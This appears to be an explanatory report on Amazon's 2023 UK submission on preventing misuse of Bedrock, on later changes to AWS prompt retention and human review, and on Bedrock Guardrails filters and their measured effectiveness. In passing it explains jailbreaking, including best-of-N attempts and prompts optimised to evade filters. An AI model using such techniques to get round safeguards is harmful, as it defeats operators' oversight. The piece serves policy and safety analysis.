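# Amazon's 2023 Bletchley policy on preventing misuse of Bedrock and Titan models

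## What did Amazon tell the UK government in 2023 about preventing misuse?

In October 2023, days before an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, Amazon gave the UK government a written account of its AI safety policies. One part described how Amazon tries to stop people from using Bedrock and Titan for harmful ends, how it detects such misuse, and what it can do in response. Amazon Bedrock is a service run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers pay to send prompts to AI models over the internet and get the output back, without owning the models or the hardware. Some of the models are Amazon's own, a family called Titan in 2023, and the rest come from outside companies, called model providers.

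Bedrock had been open to customers for only a month when Amazon described its safeguards. AWS's launch announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Is Now Generally Available* (2023), listed AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere and Stability AI as the outside providers, with Meta's Llama 2 to follow. Only one Titan model was generally available. AWS's *Amazon Titan Embeddings is now generally available* (28 September 2023) described that model as converting text into numbers for uses such as search. It could not generate text, so it could not be used to write phishing emails. Titan Text, which does generate text, was in limited preview with selected customers, and AWS (2023) did not release it generally until 29 November. Most Bedrock customers who wanted a model to write for them at the time therefore had to use another company's. Nils Durner's launch blog post, *Amazon Bedrock is GA*, reported that his personal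 account could request only Anthropic's models.

The UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked AI companies for their safety policies in September 2023, according to the UK Government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The replies came out on 27 October, the same day as the press release, and the summit followed on 1 and 2 November. The index page for the replies, part of the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), lists seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government had asked each company about nine areas: the scaling of capabilities, model evaluation, information sharing, security, vulnerability reporting, labels for AI-generated material, research on risks, misuse, and controls on training data.

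In its question on misuse, the government acknowledged that knowledgeable users can get round a model's safety features, so companies also need to watch for misuse after release. It asked companies to describe their monitoring, how they fix or report the problems they find, "including response times", and how they measure whether the monitoring works.

### Amazon's answer, step by step

The first safeguard Amazon described in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) concerns pre-training data, the large body of material from which a model first learns. Amazon wrote that it evaluates the sources of this data and takes steps to screen out data that could make a model unreliable or unsafe. Under another heading, it listed its sources as licensed data, open-source datasets and publicly available data, and said it reviews datasets for bias, toxicity and legal problems. It did not specify whether it removes dangerous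 technical knowledge, such as material on making weapons.

The next step is fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. Amazon singled out reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Amazon uses this method with a particular focus on discouraging outputs that create safety risks, then evaluates the model to see what risk remains and whether to add safeguards. In its reply on capability scaling, Amazon said it assesses whether a model makes harm more likely or more severe than internet access alone would, and concluded that Titan did not.

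All of this applies to models that Amazon trains. Anthropic and Meta were responsible for that work on Claude and Llama 2, so for many of the models Bedrock offered, the filters were the first of Amazon's own safeguards.

Amazon wrote that it had applied filters to user inputs and model outputs on Bedrock. The filters combine fixed rules with classifiers, programs that assign a text a type of harm and a level of confidence. They block prompts and responses that violate a defined policy, and no human reviews the inputs or outputs in this process. One kind of policy is a set of "denied topics", though Amazon did not make clear whether AWS or the customer chooses the topics. (In Bedrock Guardrails, a later product, the customer does.) Amazon also did not specify how confident a classifier must be before the filter blocks anything, or whether the filters covered every model on Bedrock or only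 Titan.

AWS also uses the classifiers' results to look for "patterns of potential violations and recurring behavior". A single flagged prompt may be a false alarm or come from legitimate work such as fiction writing, but many flagged prompts from the same account in a short time are harder to explain as innocent. AWS may share aggregated, anonymised metrics with model providers, but Amazon wrote that Bedrock does not store prompts or outputs and does not share them with those providers. AWS has since changed its rules on storage and human review.

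Under the system Amazon described in 2023, AWS could know that an account had repeatedly triggered a classifier with high confidence, but have no text to review. Amazon did not address this limitation, which may partly explain why the later steps in its answer rely so heavily on the customer.

After describing measures AWS takes, Amazon said that AWS "may" use automated abuse detection to scan inputs and outputs for harmful content, such as content that incites violence. Amazon did not explain how this differs from the filters, which also run classifiers over inputs and outputs. Most likely, the filters stop individual exchanges, while abuse detection is meant to identify customers who are breaking the rules.

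If AWS has a concern, it may ask the customer for information about its use of Bedrock and its compliance with the rules. If the customer carries on, AWS may suspend its access. Amazon listed four things it takes into account:

- how severe the activity is
- whether it recurs
- whether the customer cooperates
- whether the customer has mechanisms of its own to prevent misuse

It is unclear when AWS would suspend a customer. AWS requires only conduct that "may violate" a policy, which is a low standard of proof, but it describes suspension as a response to a customer who "continues" such conduct. This could mean that a first offence, even a grave one, would lead to a question rather than a suspension. The severity factor suggests that a grave first offence could lead to suspension. Amazon gave no example that would settle this.

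The last paragraph of the answer describes AWS Trust & Safety, a dedicated team that investigates reports of abuse from third parties. Amazon said the team has "robust triage and escalation processes", supports red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and belongs to outside bodies such as the World Economic Forum's Global Coalition on Digital Safety. Reports from outsiders work well when the abuse is visible and traceable, as with a server that sends spam. The examples of reportable abuse that Amazon gives elsewhere in the document, suspicious activity on a rented server or in a storage bucket, are of this older kind. But someone who receives a fraudulent email will rarely know which model wrote it or which cloud service hosted the model.

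### The rules that AWS enforces

These powers are based on three sets of rules. The oldest is the Acceptable Use Policy, which covers everything AWS sells and was last updated on 1 July 2021, more than two years before Bedrock opened. It forbids illegal or fraudulent activity, violations of other people's rights, encouragement of violence or terrorism, content that promotes child sexual abuse, attacks on computers and networks, and spam. AWS "may investigate" suspected breaches and may remove or disable access to offending content or resources. When judging whether a breach has occurred, AWS may consider the customer's willingness to comply and the processes it has in place. Two of the four suspension factors that Amazon gave the UK government therefore seem to come from this older cloud-hosting policy.

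The AWS Responsible AI Policy was new in 2023, and it applies to all of the company's AI services, including outside providers' models on Bedrock. It has seven prohibitions. Customers may not use the services for:

- deliberate disinformation or deception
- violations of privacy, such as unlawful tracking
- imitation of a person's voice or likeness without consent, including sexual imagery
- harm to minors
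- harassment or harm of individuals or groups, or encouragement of it
- deliberate evasion of safety filters, or prompts meant to make a model break AWS's policies
- lethal action by a weapon without human authorisation or control

AWS last updated this policy on 13 January 2025, and the seven prohibitions still match the list Amazon gave the UK government. The current text also tells customers who use AI for consequential decisions, such as hiring, lending or medical diagnosis, to assess the risks and arrange human oversight. It makes customers responsible for obeying AI laws such as the EU AI Act, and requires them to give AWS information about their intended uses on request, a duty Amazon had cited in 2023.

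Because the policy bans evading filters, an attempted jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards) is a breach even if it fails. The policy has no exception for safety researchers. Neither AWS policy mentions biological or chemical weapons by name, but the general bans on illegal activity and serious harm would presumably cover a customer who sought help with one.

The third set belongs to the model providers. Amazon reserved the right to suspend a customer for breaking either its own acceptable use policy or a provider's. According to Amazon, a provider such as Anthropic received no prompts or outputs from Bedrock, and at most some anonymised totals. Anthropic therefore depended on AWS to notice if a Bedrock customer broke its rules.

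### What Amazon promised

In the section on misuse, Amazon mostly described its practices. AWS screens data, fine-tunes its models, filters prompts and outputs, monitors metrics and investigates reports. Amazon also said that AWS may choose to share metrics with providers, run abuse detection, demand information or suspend access. It did not commit in that section to any particular future action, or to continuing the practices it described.

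Amazon's commitments are in other parts of its document, mainly its reply on vulnerability reporting. There Amazon said it was "committed to quickly investigating all reports upon receipt" and to working with others in the industry on new ways to address risk. It also said it intended to join programmes for sharing intelligence about threats from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). This last statement is the most closely related to misuse, but Amazon didn't name a programme or set a date.

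The government had asked companies to describe their processes, and Amazon did. But a description can go out of date without anyone breaking a promise, and that includes the firmest-sounding statement in Amazon's answer, that Bedrock doesn't store prompts.

### How the answer compares with the government's six practices

The UK government published its own list of good practices on the same day, in the main paper of *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Misuse was one of two areas it added to the six on which leading companies had already made commitments in July 2023. The list was not mandatory, and it goes into far more detail than the questions the companies had answered. It is a fairer test of how complete Amazon's safeguards looked on paper than of whether Amazon did what it was asked.

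| Government's recommended practice | What Amazon described | What Amazon left out |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and respond to patterns of misuse | Classifier metrics that reveal repeated violations | Public figures on blocked prompts or banned users; a retention period for logs |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Rules and classifiers on both | How well the filters work, or hold up against jailbreaks |
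| Take further measures against harmful outputs | Fine-tuning with human feedback | Standing instructions to the model; picking the least harmful of several outputs |
| Restrict access for suspicious users | Suspension, after weighing four factors | Warnings, rate limits, appeals, identity checks |
| Prepare for worst-case misuse | No plan specific to misuse | Rapid rollback or withdrawal of a model |
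| Keep assessing the safeguards | General testing of models after release | Detection rates, false alarms, costs to users |

Amazon did best on filters and fine-tuning, which are mostly engineering. It did worst where the government wanted procedures that outsiders could hold it to.

Two of Amazon's omissions leave parts of the question unanswered. Amazon gave no response times; the closest it came was "quickly", in the passage on vulnerability reports. It also did not explain how it measures the efficacy of its monitoring. This second omission is more serious, because Amazon's description would fit a classifier that catches 40% of harmful prompts as well as one that catches 95%.

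The UK Government recommended tiered "Know Your Customer" checks, stricter for riskier models or heavier use, partly to stop banned users from opening new accounts. Amazon did not mention any such checks. It also left out a relevant measure it did have: before Durner could request Anthropic's models, he had to fill in a form stating his intended users and use cases. This is weaker than an identity check because it relies on what customers say about themselves.

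The government also wanted companies to let users appeal when their access is cut, and to decide in advance when they would tell the authorities about a dangerous user. Amazon did not describe an appeal process. Its section on data covers only demands from governments, which AWS would try to redirect to the customer. AWS would disclose content only if legally compelled. Amazon did not discuss whether AWS would ever go to the police unprompted.

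Amazon and the UK Government disagreed most sharply over privacy. The government advised that strong monitoring generally combines automated and human review, because automated review can miss intricate problems, and that investigators of severe misuse may need logs from several months back. Amazon instead offered no human review and no stored prompts. This is a defensible choice for a business whose customers send it confidential documents, and the government acknowledged that long retention and human review can intrude on privacy. But the government also suggested sampling blocked requests as one way to find out how often a filter blocks innocent ones, and a company cannot easily do that if it keeps no prompts and has nobody read them.

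### What reviewers made of it

*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, was the most systematic assessment at the time. The review, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, compared six companies' replies with all 42 practices on the government's list. A group of 15 researchers gave a reply 2 points for each practice it met, 1 if it might meet it and 0 if it failed, and at least two people checked each score. Amazon got 58% of the possible points. Anthropic scored highest with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each and OpenAI with 74%. Meta scored lowest with 48%.

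The 58% is a score for the whole document. Misuse accounts for six of the 42 practices, and so for at most 12 of the 84 points. The written review gives no separate misuse score for Amazon, and one can't be calculated from the total, which is compatible with almost any result on those six practices. Like most of the group, Amazon did not address worst-case misuse and rapid withdrawal. The reviewers reported that no company met the practice on that subject, so Amazon must have lost at least one point there.

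Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found Amazon's reply short and less detailed than the other companies' replies. They praised its account of physical security at data centres but marked it down for information sharing, partly because Amazon did not mention model cards (published summaries of a model's uses and limits). That criticism seems a little harsh, since Amazon had described its "AI Service Cards", which serve much the same purpose, and wrote that it was developing one for Titan.

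Nate Soares and Matthew Gray reached a similar ranking from a very different starting point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival, published their rankings in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. Both put Amazon fifth of six, ahead of only Meta. Soares, who had skimmed the policies, thought Amazon's was far worse than Microsoft's, while Gray, who had read them more closely, thought it was only modestly worse. Soares called misuse monitoring reasonable to set up but doubted it would do much against the dangers that worried him most.

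A later review, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, was blunter, dismissing Amazon's reply as "generic corporate speak". It also suggested that Amazon perhaps did not yet need real policies for frontier models because it was not developing them. That reasoning works for Titan but not for Bedrock, where Amazon was already selling access to Claude, a model from Anthropic, one of the other companies the government had questioned. The potential for misuse depends on which models customers can reach, and Amazon's filters and suspensions applied to Claude as well as its own models.

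Gray doubted that any of these rankings could show much. Unless a company rejects the premise of a question or gives an obviously bad answer, he wrote in the MIRI post, "there isn't actually much to evaluate". He gave the example of bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws. One company offered at most $15,000 and another $20,000, and he could not tell whether the difference mattered. He thought a meaningful judgement would have to draw on the companies' track records.

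## Does AWS still leave customers' prompts unread and unstored?

AWS still leaves prompts unread and unstored for most models on Bedrock, but not for the most capable ones. Customers who use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its successors must, with some exceptions, let AWS keep every prompt and output for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read them. In 2023, Amazon told the UK government that its classifiers worked without human review and that Bedrock did not store prompts or outputs or share them with model providers, with no exception for any model. AWS now says again that it does not share prompts or outputs with providers, but its terms provided for such sharing for twelve weeks in the summer of 2026.

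### Little changed before 2026

AWS at first repeated the 2023 answer almost word for word in its public documentation. In the August 2024 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS described the system as "fully automated" and ruled out human review of prompts and outputs, or human access to them. This went slightly further than the 2023 answer, which had ruled out human review only while classifiers were sorting the text.

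The main addition was a check for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images that customers upload. AWS said it might use two techniques, hash matching and classifiers. Hash matching reduces an image to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images, so it finds copies but not new material. A classifier can also flag uncatalogued images, but it is sometimes wrong. If the check found apparent CSAM, Bedrock would block the request and return an error message, and AWS might report the incident to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Because AWS had ruled out human access to prompts, no employee would have checked the automated result before a report was made.

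AWS has since closed that gap by checking images that a model produces as well as images that customers upload, according to the November 2026 version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS may store and review a flagged item, but only to decide whether it is CSAM. It also now writes that Bedrock "may" block the request, instead of "will".

AWS kept the old wording for Nova Forge models, which are customised versions of Amazon's own Nova models that customers can run on SageMaker, a separate AWS service. In April 2026, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* still ruled out storage and human review for those models.

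### The new terms of June 2026

The AWS Service Terms, which are part of every customer's contract, changed twice in the first nine days of June 2026 and again in September. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, saved the text before and after each revision. The table shows what the clauses on Bedrock abuse detection allowed.

| Date of the terms | Storage of prompts and outputs | Review by AWS | Transfer to Anthropic |
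|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 1 June 2026 | Up to 30 days, for any model | Apparent CSAM | Not mentioned |
| 9 June 2026 | Up to 30 days, for listed models | Any potential violation | With the customer's consent, for certain models |
| 1 September 2026 | As in June | As in June | Clause deleted |

On 1 June AWS also dropped the word "automated" from its description of abuse detection. For the next eight days, the terms would have let AWS store the traffic of any model on Bedrock, though only to look for violations. The 9 June revision, which ConductAtlas also recorded, limited storage to the models that AWS lists in its documentation, but expanded review from CSAM to any potential violation of AWS's or a provider's rules.

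These clauses also affect some people who have never used Bedrock directly, because AWS runs many of its other AI products on Bedrock, and Bedrock's abuse detection may apply to those products too. According to ConductAtlas, AWS told users of Kiro, its coding tool, in the September revision that if they select certain models, it may retain their inputs and outputs and have people review them.

### Fable 5 and the requirement to share data

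The revision of 9 June coincided with the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In its launch post, AWS told customers that to use the model they had to opt in to data sharing by choosing a setting called `provider_data_share`. This allowed Bedrock to keep their prompts and outputs and share them with the model provider. Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review. AWS warned that once a customer opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

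Another change to the terms on 16 June concerned metadata, the information that accompanies a request. ConductAtlas reported that it allows AWS to tell Anthropic what metadata is in requests from certain products, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, so that Anthropic can track their use. This is separate from abuse detection and doesn't cover the prompts themselves.

The requirement to share prompts lasted until the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September. AWS then deleted the transfer clause from its terms and introduced a new setting, `aws_review`, under which "Amazon personnel" do the reviewing, according to its 7 September news roundup (AWS, 2026). The deleted clause had required customers' consent to the transfer, which is no longer needed because AWS ended the transfer too.

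### Did any prompts reach Anthropic?

The public record doesn't settle whether customers' data leaves AWS. In June, AWS said in its launch post that it does, but told customers in a shorter launch notice (AWS, 2026) that Bedrock keeps their data within AWS. The mid-June version of AWS's *Data retention* stated that prompts and outputs "are shared with Anthropic". But Anthropic told Bedrock customers in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that "retained data stays in AWS".

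Anthropic's sentence was already public by 10 June, the day after the launch, when Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, pointed out at Securosis that it conflicted with AWS's account. He suggested that both companies could be right if the data stays on AWS's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read it there. Neither company has confirmed this, and it would still count as sharing for a customer worried about who reads its prompts.

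Data could have been shared for less than twelve weeks. AWS withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June because of a US export control order, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, so the first period lasted three days. The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tested the model for *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* and found that it was back by 5 July, still under `provider_data_share`. That leaves about two months before the September change.

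*Amazon Bedrock*, an answer on the AWS re:Post customer forum, quotes the company's documentation on how Bedrock runs outside models. AWS copies each provider's software into accounts that the Bedrock team controls, and the provider can't access those accounts or see the prompts in them. But this only describes where a model runs, and AWS could still have sent copies of the stored prompts elsewhere.

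AWS now writes that sharing with providers "is not supported today". AWS may never have built a way to send the data, but "today" doesn't rule out sharing during the summer. The safest conclusion is that customers of Fable 5 gave permission for their prompts to go to Anthropic, and that nobody outside the two companies can tell whether any were sent.

### How the retention modes work now

Customers control storage and review through a setting AWS calls the data retention mode. The current version of AWS's *Data retention* describes four main modes.

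| Mode | What AWS may keep | Whether AWS staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | Nothing | No |
| `default` | Whatever the model's own policy requires | No |
| `aws_review` | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, if the model requires review | Yes, if the model requires review |
| `provider_data_share` (legacy) | Same as `aws_review` | Same as `aws_review` |

AWS ranks the modes from least to most permissive, in the order shown in the table. Each model has a minimum mode, and customers can use the model only if their own mode ranks at least that high. `provider_data_share` still ranks highest, so customers who chose it in June can keep using Fable 5 without changing anything, even though AWS no longer acts on the permission to share.

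A customer can set a mode for a whole account, separately in each geographic region, or for a single project within the account. A project's mode overrides the account's. A fifth value, `inherit`, means that no choice has been made at that level. If both the project and the account are set to `inherit`, the model's default applies.

Suppose a company sets its account to `none` and leaves its projects on `inherit`. An employee sends a prompt to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model released before Fable 5. Opus 4.8 accepts all four modes, including `none`, so Bedrock answers and stores nothing. The employee then sends the same prompt to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Fable 5.2 requires at least `aws_review`, which ranks above `none`, so Bedrock rejects the request with an error. Changing the account to `default` wouldn't help, since that also ranks below `aws_review`.

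To use Fable 5.2, the company has to choose `aws_review` for the account or for one project. Bedrock then stores Fable 5.2 prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. It still stores nothing from Opus 4.8, even under the same account, because this setting only determines what AWS is allowed to do, and Opus 4.8 doesn't require storage.

AWS was less clear about this in June. It listed Opus 4.8 as accepting only `default` and `provider_data_share`, which would have prevented an account set to `none` from using the model. On the same page, AWS wrote that nothing had changed for models older than Fable 5.

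Even under `none`, AWS may store images that the CSAM check flags. AWS defines that mode as writing no request or response to lasting storage, but it also reserves the right to store flagged images. It describes Bedrock's privacy design as "subject to" the check, so the check probably takes priority.

### Which models get which treatment

AWS still leaves prompts unread and unstored for Claude models released before Fable 5, and it writes that most models on Bedrock do not require human review. For Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps all traffic. Its abuse detection documentation limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but in its retention documentation AWS writes that it may review "any request", so a cautious customer would assume that any request can be reviewed. AWS writes that it keeps the data for "up to" 30 days, while Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets 30 days as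 the minimum, with longer storage for safety investigations or where the law requires it.

For OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, again for up to 30 days, and runs further automated checks on it. The exempt models are gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and the two "Safeguard" models based on them. AWS doesn't mention human review of OpenAI traffic in its documentation, though the Service Terms seem to permit it when AWS detects a potential violation. Eligible customers can ask for zero data retention, which means AWS stores nothing after it answers the request.

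Fable customers get zero retention through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme Anthropic and AWS announced on 1 September. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, AWS offered eligible customers zero retention for internal use until 31 December 2026. After that, customers are meant to be able to keep the stored prompts in their own AWS accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems will scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes alerts that go straight to the customer and don't require review by Anthropic's staff.

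This should work well when the customer is the victim, as with stolen credentials, but less well when the customer, or the person who receives the alerts, is misusing the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also has to find people to handle the alerts. Anthropic keeps its real-time classifiers running for these customers and can withdraw zero retention if it finds misuse. Anthropic said it required storage so that it could look for patterns across many requests, but until the new system is ready, nobody is storing these customers' traffic for that purpose.

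### Farris's objection and the case for retention

Farris's main complaint in June was that Bedrock had lost the neutrality that made it valuable. Regulated and European organisations had chosen Bedrock over going directly to Anthropic because they could use Anthropic's models without letting Anthropic see their data. Bedrock was now, he wrote, "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". Customers would have to revise contracts and privacy records because Anthropic would also have access to their data. InfoQ quoted one German practitioner who called the requirement a "deal breaker", and another user who feared that a health-data agreement with AWS would not cover Anthropic.

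He was equally critical of how AWS introduced the change. Security teams got no warning. Anyone with the right key could opt a whole account in with one command, and AWS logged some of these changes where existing monitoring tools might miss them. He wrote that the documentation at launch omitted the policy that let administrators block the setting.

Anthropic defends retention by saying that some misuse is visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Others are espionage and extortion campaigns, where each step may look harmless. The argument is good, but it is stronger for the campaigns than for the jailbreaks. If a classifier flags most of the hundreds of attempts, AWS could spot the pattern just by counting flags, as it said it did in 2023. A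 campaign made of innocent-looking requests may trigger no flags, and investigators would need the text of the requests to piece it together.

But the reason for retaining prompts doesn't explain why the provider needed access to them. AWS now does the reviews itself, which suggests that Anthropic could get the safety benefit without seeing the prompts. Farris's objection has largely prevailed on that point.

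AWS answers concerns about control by saying that no customer has to accept review. Fable 5.2 won't run until a customer opts in, and administrators can now block every mode except `none` across their organisation. They can also allow storage while blocking human review. But the block only prevents changes to the mode, and new accounts start at `inherit`, so administrators must first set each one to `none`, as AWS re:Post's *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization* explains. An account left at `inherit` can't use Fable 5.2, but it can use models whose defaults allow AWS to store data.

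### Was it a broken promise?

AWS probably no longer leaves customers' prompts unread and unstored, since Amazon's 2023 policy described that practice but did not commit to continuing it. When AWS introduced storage and human review for Fable 5, it asked customers to opt in and made no change for older Claude models. The 1 June revision departed furthest from the 2023 practice by allowing storage for every model without an opt-in, though AWS narrowed it eight days later.

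The change also brought AWS closer to the UK government's 2023 advice on human review and logs, so it would be odd to fault Amazon for breaking its word. Amazon's 2023 answer is still mostly accurate for the older models, but it is now wrong about storage and human review for some of the most powerful models on Bedrock.

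## What did Bedrock Guardrails and later safety policies add?

In November 2023, a month after Amazon's answer to the UK government, AWS announced Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that customers can switch on for their own applications. In February 2025, Amazon promised in its Frontier Model Safety Framework not to release its own most capable models without safeguards. Neither measure does much about a customer who sets out to misuse another company's model on Bedrock.

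### How a guardrail works

A guardrail sits between a customer's application and the model, and checks what passes in each direction. AWS's *Announcing new tools and capabilities to enable responsible AI innovation* gives the example of an online bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice and abusive language. The bank would build its guardrail from some or all of these parts:

- content filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct (criminal activity) and prompt attacks (attempts to override a model's instructions or safeguards)
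- denied topics, which the bank describes itself
- word filters, with a ready-made list of profanities and up to 10,000 phrases of the bank's own
- filters for personal data, such as names and email addresses
- grounding checks, which flag answers that the source material does not support
- Automated Reasoning checks, which use formal logic to catch factual errors

The last two mainly protect users from a model's mistakes, so they matter less for misuse.

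When someone types a message to the assistant, the guardrail checks it against the bank's settings. If it passes, the model answers, and the guardrail checks the answer too. If either the message or the answer fails, the user sees a message the bank wrote in advance. The guardrail can also mask personal data instead of blocking the whole text. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock now available with new safety filters* gives an example in which an employee asked a model to summarise a customer service call and put the caller's name, email address and booking number at the top. The guardrail let the summary through but masked all three. Guardrails don't check the reasoning that some models write before they answer, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

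For each type of harm, a classifier gives the text a confidence level of none, low, medium or high. The customer then chooses a filter strength, which determines how confident the classifier must be before the guardrail blocks anything. Suppose the classifier rates a prompt as violent with medium confidence. Under the rules in AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the result depends on the strength of the violence filter:

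| Filter strength | Confidence levels it blocks | What happens to this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | No levels | The model receives it |
| Low | High | The model receives it |
| Medium | High and medium | The guardrail blocks it |
| High | High, medium and low | The guardrail blocks it |

The rating measures how likely the text is to be violent, not how dangerous it is, so a gory scene from a crime novel could easily get a higher rating than a quietly worded threat. Customers can set different strengths for prompts and responses. They can also choose "Detect (no action)", described in AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. The prompt would then reach the model at every strength, and the guardrail would only report what it found.

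### How the product grew

AWS released Guardrails generally in April 2024 and has since extended it from text to images, and from single applications to whole companies.

| Date | What AWS added |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Preview, with denied topics and four harm categories |
| 23 April 2024 | General release, with filters for misconduct, prompt attacks, words and personal data |
| July 2024 | A separate API, so that customers can check text without calling a Bedrock model |
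| 28 March 2025 | General release of image filters |
| 8 April 2025 | A monitor mode for trying out settings, and access rules that make a guardrail compulsory |
| 3 April 2026 | General release of enforcement across all of a company's AWS accounts |
| 29 November 2026 | Limited preview of checks that take earlier messages into account |

The separate API lets a customer use Guardrails with models that AWS doesn't host, such as Google's Gemini, as AWS advertises on its product page.

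The November 2026 preview addresses a weakness, because a request can look innocent when read without the messages before it. According to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), the application supplies its own instructions and the earlier conversation, and Guardrails selects the relevant parts. There are two checks, one for prompt attacks and one for security threats. If the security check finds a problem when an AI agent is about to use a tool, the application can stop the agent, ask the user to confirm or just log the event.

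### How much does it block?

When Guardrails became generally available, AWS wrote that it helped customers "block as much as 85% more harmful content" than the protection built into "some" models on Bedrock. A news report by Anirban Ghoshal gave the figure as "up to 85% of harmful content", a much stronger claim. If a model refuses 40 out of 100 harmful prompts on its own, blocking 85% more would bring the total to 74. If it refuses only 10, the total would rise to 18 or 19.

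A model that already refuses more than 54 of the 100 could not improve by 85%, because the total would exceed 100. The figure can therefore only describe models with fairly weak protection of their own. In the launch post, AWS did not name those models or describe the test prompts or filter settings.

AWS has described its later figure, 88%, in two ways. In March 2025, AWS said in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) that Guardrails blocks up to 88% of harmful text and images. In an April blog post, AWS called it "up to 88% accuracy". These are different measures. If 100 out of 1,000 messages are harmful, a filter that blocks nothing is still 90% accurate. AWS was still advertising 88% in its April 2026 announcement.

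*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an outside test, produced lower numbers. It drew on more than 150 safety policies from eight areas, including finance, law, social media and cybersecurity. The researchers used language models to write examples that broke specific rules, along with harmless examples on the same subjects, and tested 19 filters on them. Bedrock's filter caught about 80% of the harmful cybersecurity examples, its best result, and about 27% of those based on the EU AI Act, its worst. It caught less than half of the harmful examples in ten of the twelve sets of results.

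Bedrock did far better than Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, which never caught more than 13%. But IBM's small Granite Guardian (3B) model beat Bedrock in all twelve sets, catching between 55% and 90%. It also scored higher on a measure that penalises false alarms, so it was not just flagging more of everything.

The test probably held Bedrock to a stricter standard than many customers would. Some of its rules concern things like cheating at school or unfair hiring. AWS's standard harm categories don't obviously cover these, although a customer could add them as denied topics. The results also depend on the filter strength the testers chose. Two of the authors have ties to Virtue AI, which sells AI security products.

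AWS's figures don't strictly contradict the test, since "up to 88%" is a best case and Bedrock's best result was 80%. Customers should still expect well under 88% on unfamiliar material, and even less against a determined attacker. Kang and colleagues found that all 19 filters remained vulnerable to prompts optimised to get past them. Guardrails has changed since 2025, and there seems to be no comparable public test of the 2026 versions.

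### Whom does it restrain?

Guardrails is useful to a customer who wants to control how other people use its application. The bank in AWS's example has good reason to stop users from using its assistant for other purposes. But a fraudster who opens an AWS account to write scam messages is the customer, and can leave Guardrails off.

Compulsory guardrails do not change this, because customers decide whether to make them compulsory. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* (2025) lists access rules that let a company require its staff and software to use a guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a more thorough version. A company's security team chooses a guardrail in the management account, which controls the company's other accounts, and Bedrock applies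 it to every model request those accounts make. Departments can add their own guardrails, and Bedrock enforces all of them together, so a weak one does not cancel a strong one.

This should help against careless employees and against someone who steals a login from one of the company's ordinary accounts, as long as the thief can't change the policy. A hostile customer, however, also has a management account, which is where both the guardrail and the policy come from, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*.

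Hostile customers still face any refusals the provider trained into the model, as well as AWS's abuse detection, which includes a check for child sexual abuse images. If they use one of Amazon's own models, Amazon also moderates the prompts and outputs. These safeguards matter most for the 2023 policy because they don't depend on the customer's goodwill.

When Amazon mentioned "denied topics" in its 2023 answer, shortly before AWS announced Guardrails, it was probably describing that product, at least in part. If so, some of what Amazon presented as filtering on Bedrock was optional for customers.

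### From Titan to Nova

In November 2023, AWS said it had trained Titan to detect and block harmful content. It also announced the service card for Titan Text that Amazon had told the UK government it was preparing. At the same time, it previewed Titan Image Generator, an image model that filters prompts and outputs and adds an invisible watermark to every image by default.

In December 2024 Amazon introduced Nova, which replaced Titan as its main family of models. Two months later it published the Frontier Model Safety Framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nova Premier was the first model Amazon evaluated under the framework, and concludes that it was safe to release.

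### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

The framework followed from commitments that Amazon and other companies had made at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. It sets three "critical capability thresholds". Amazon considers that a model has crossed one if it can do any of the following:

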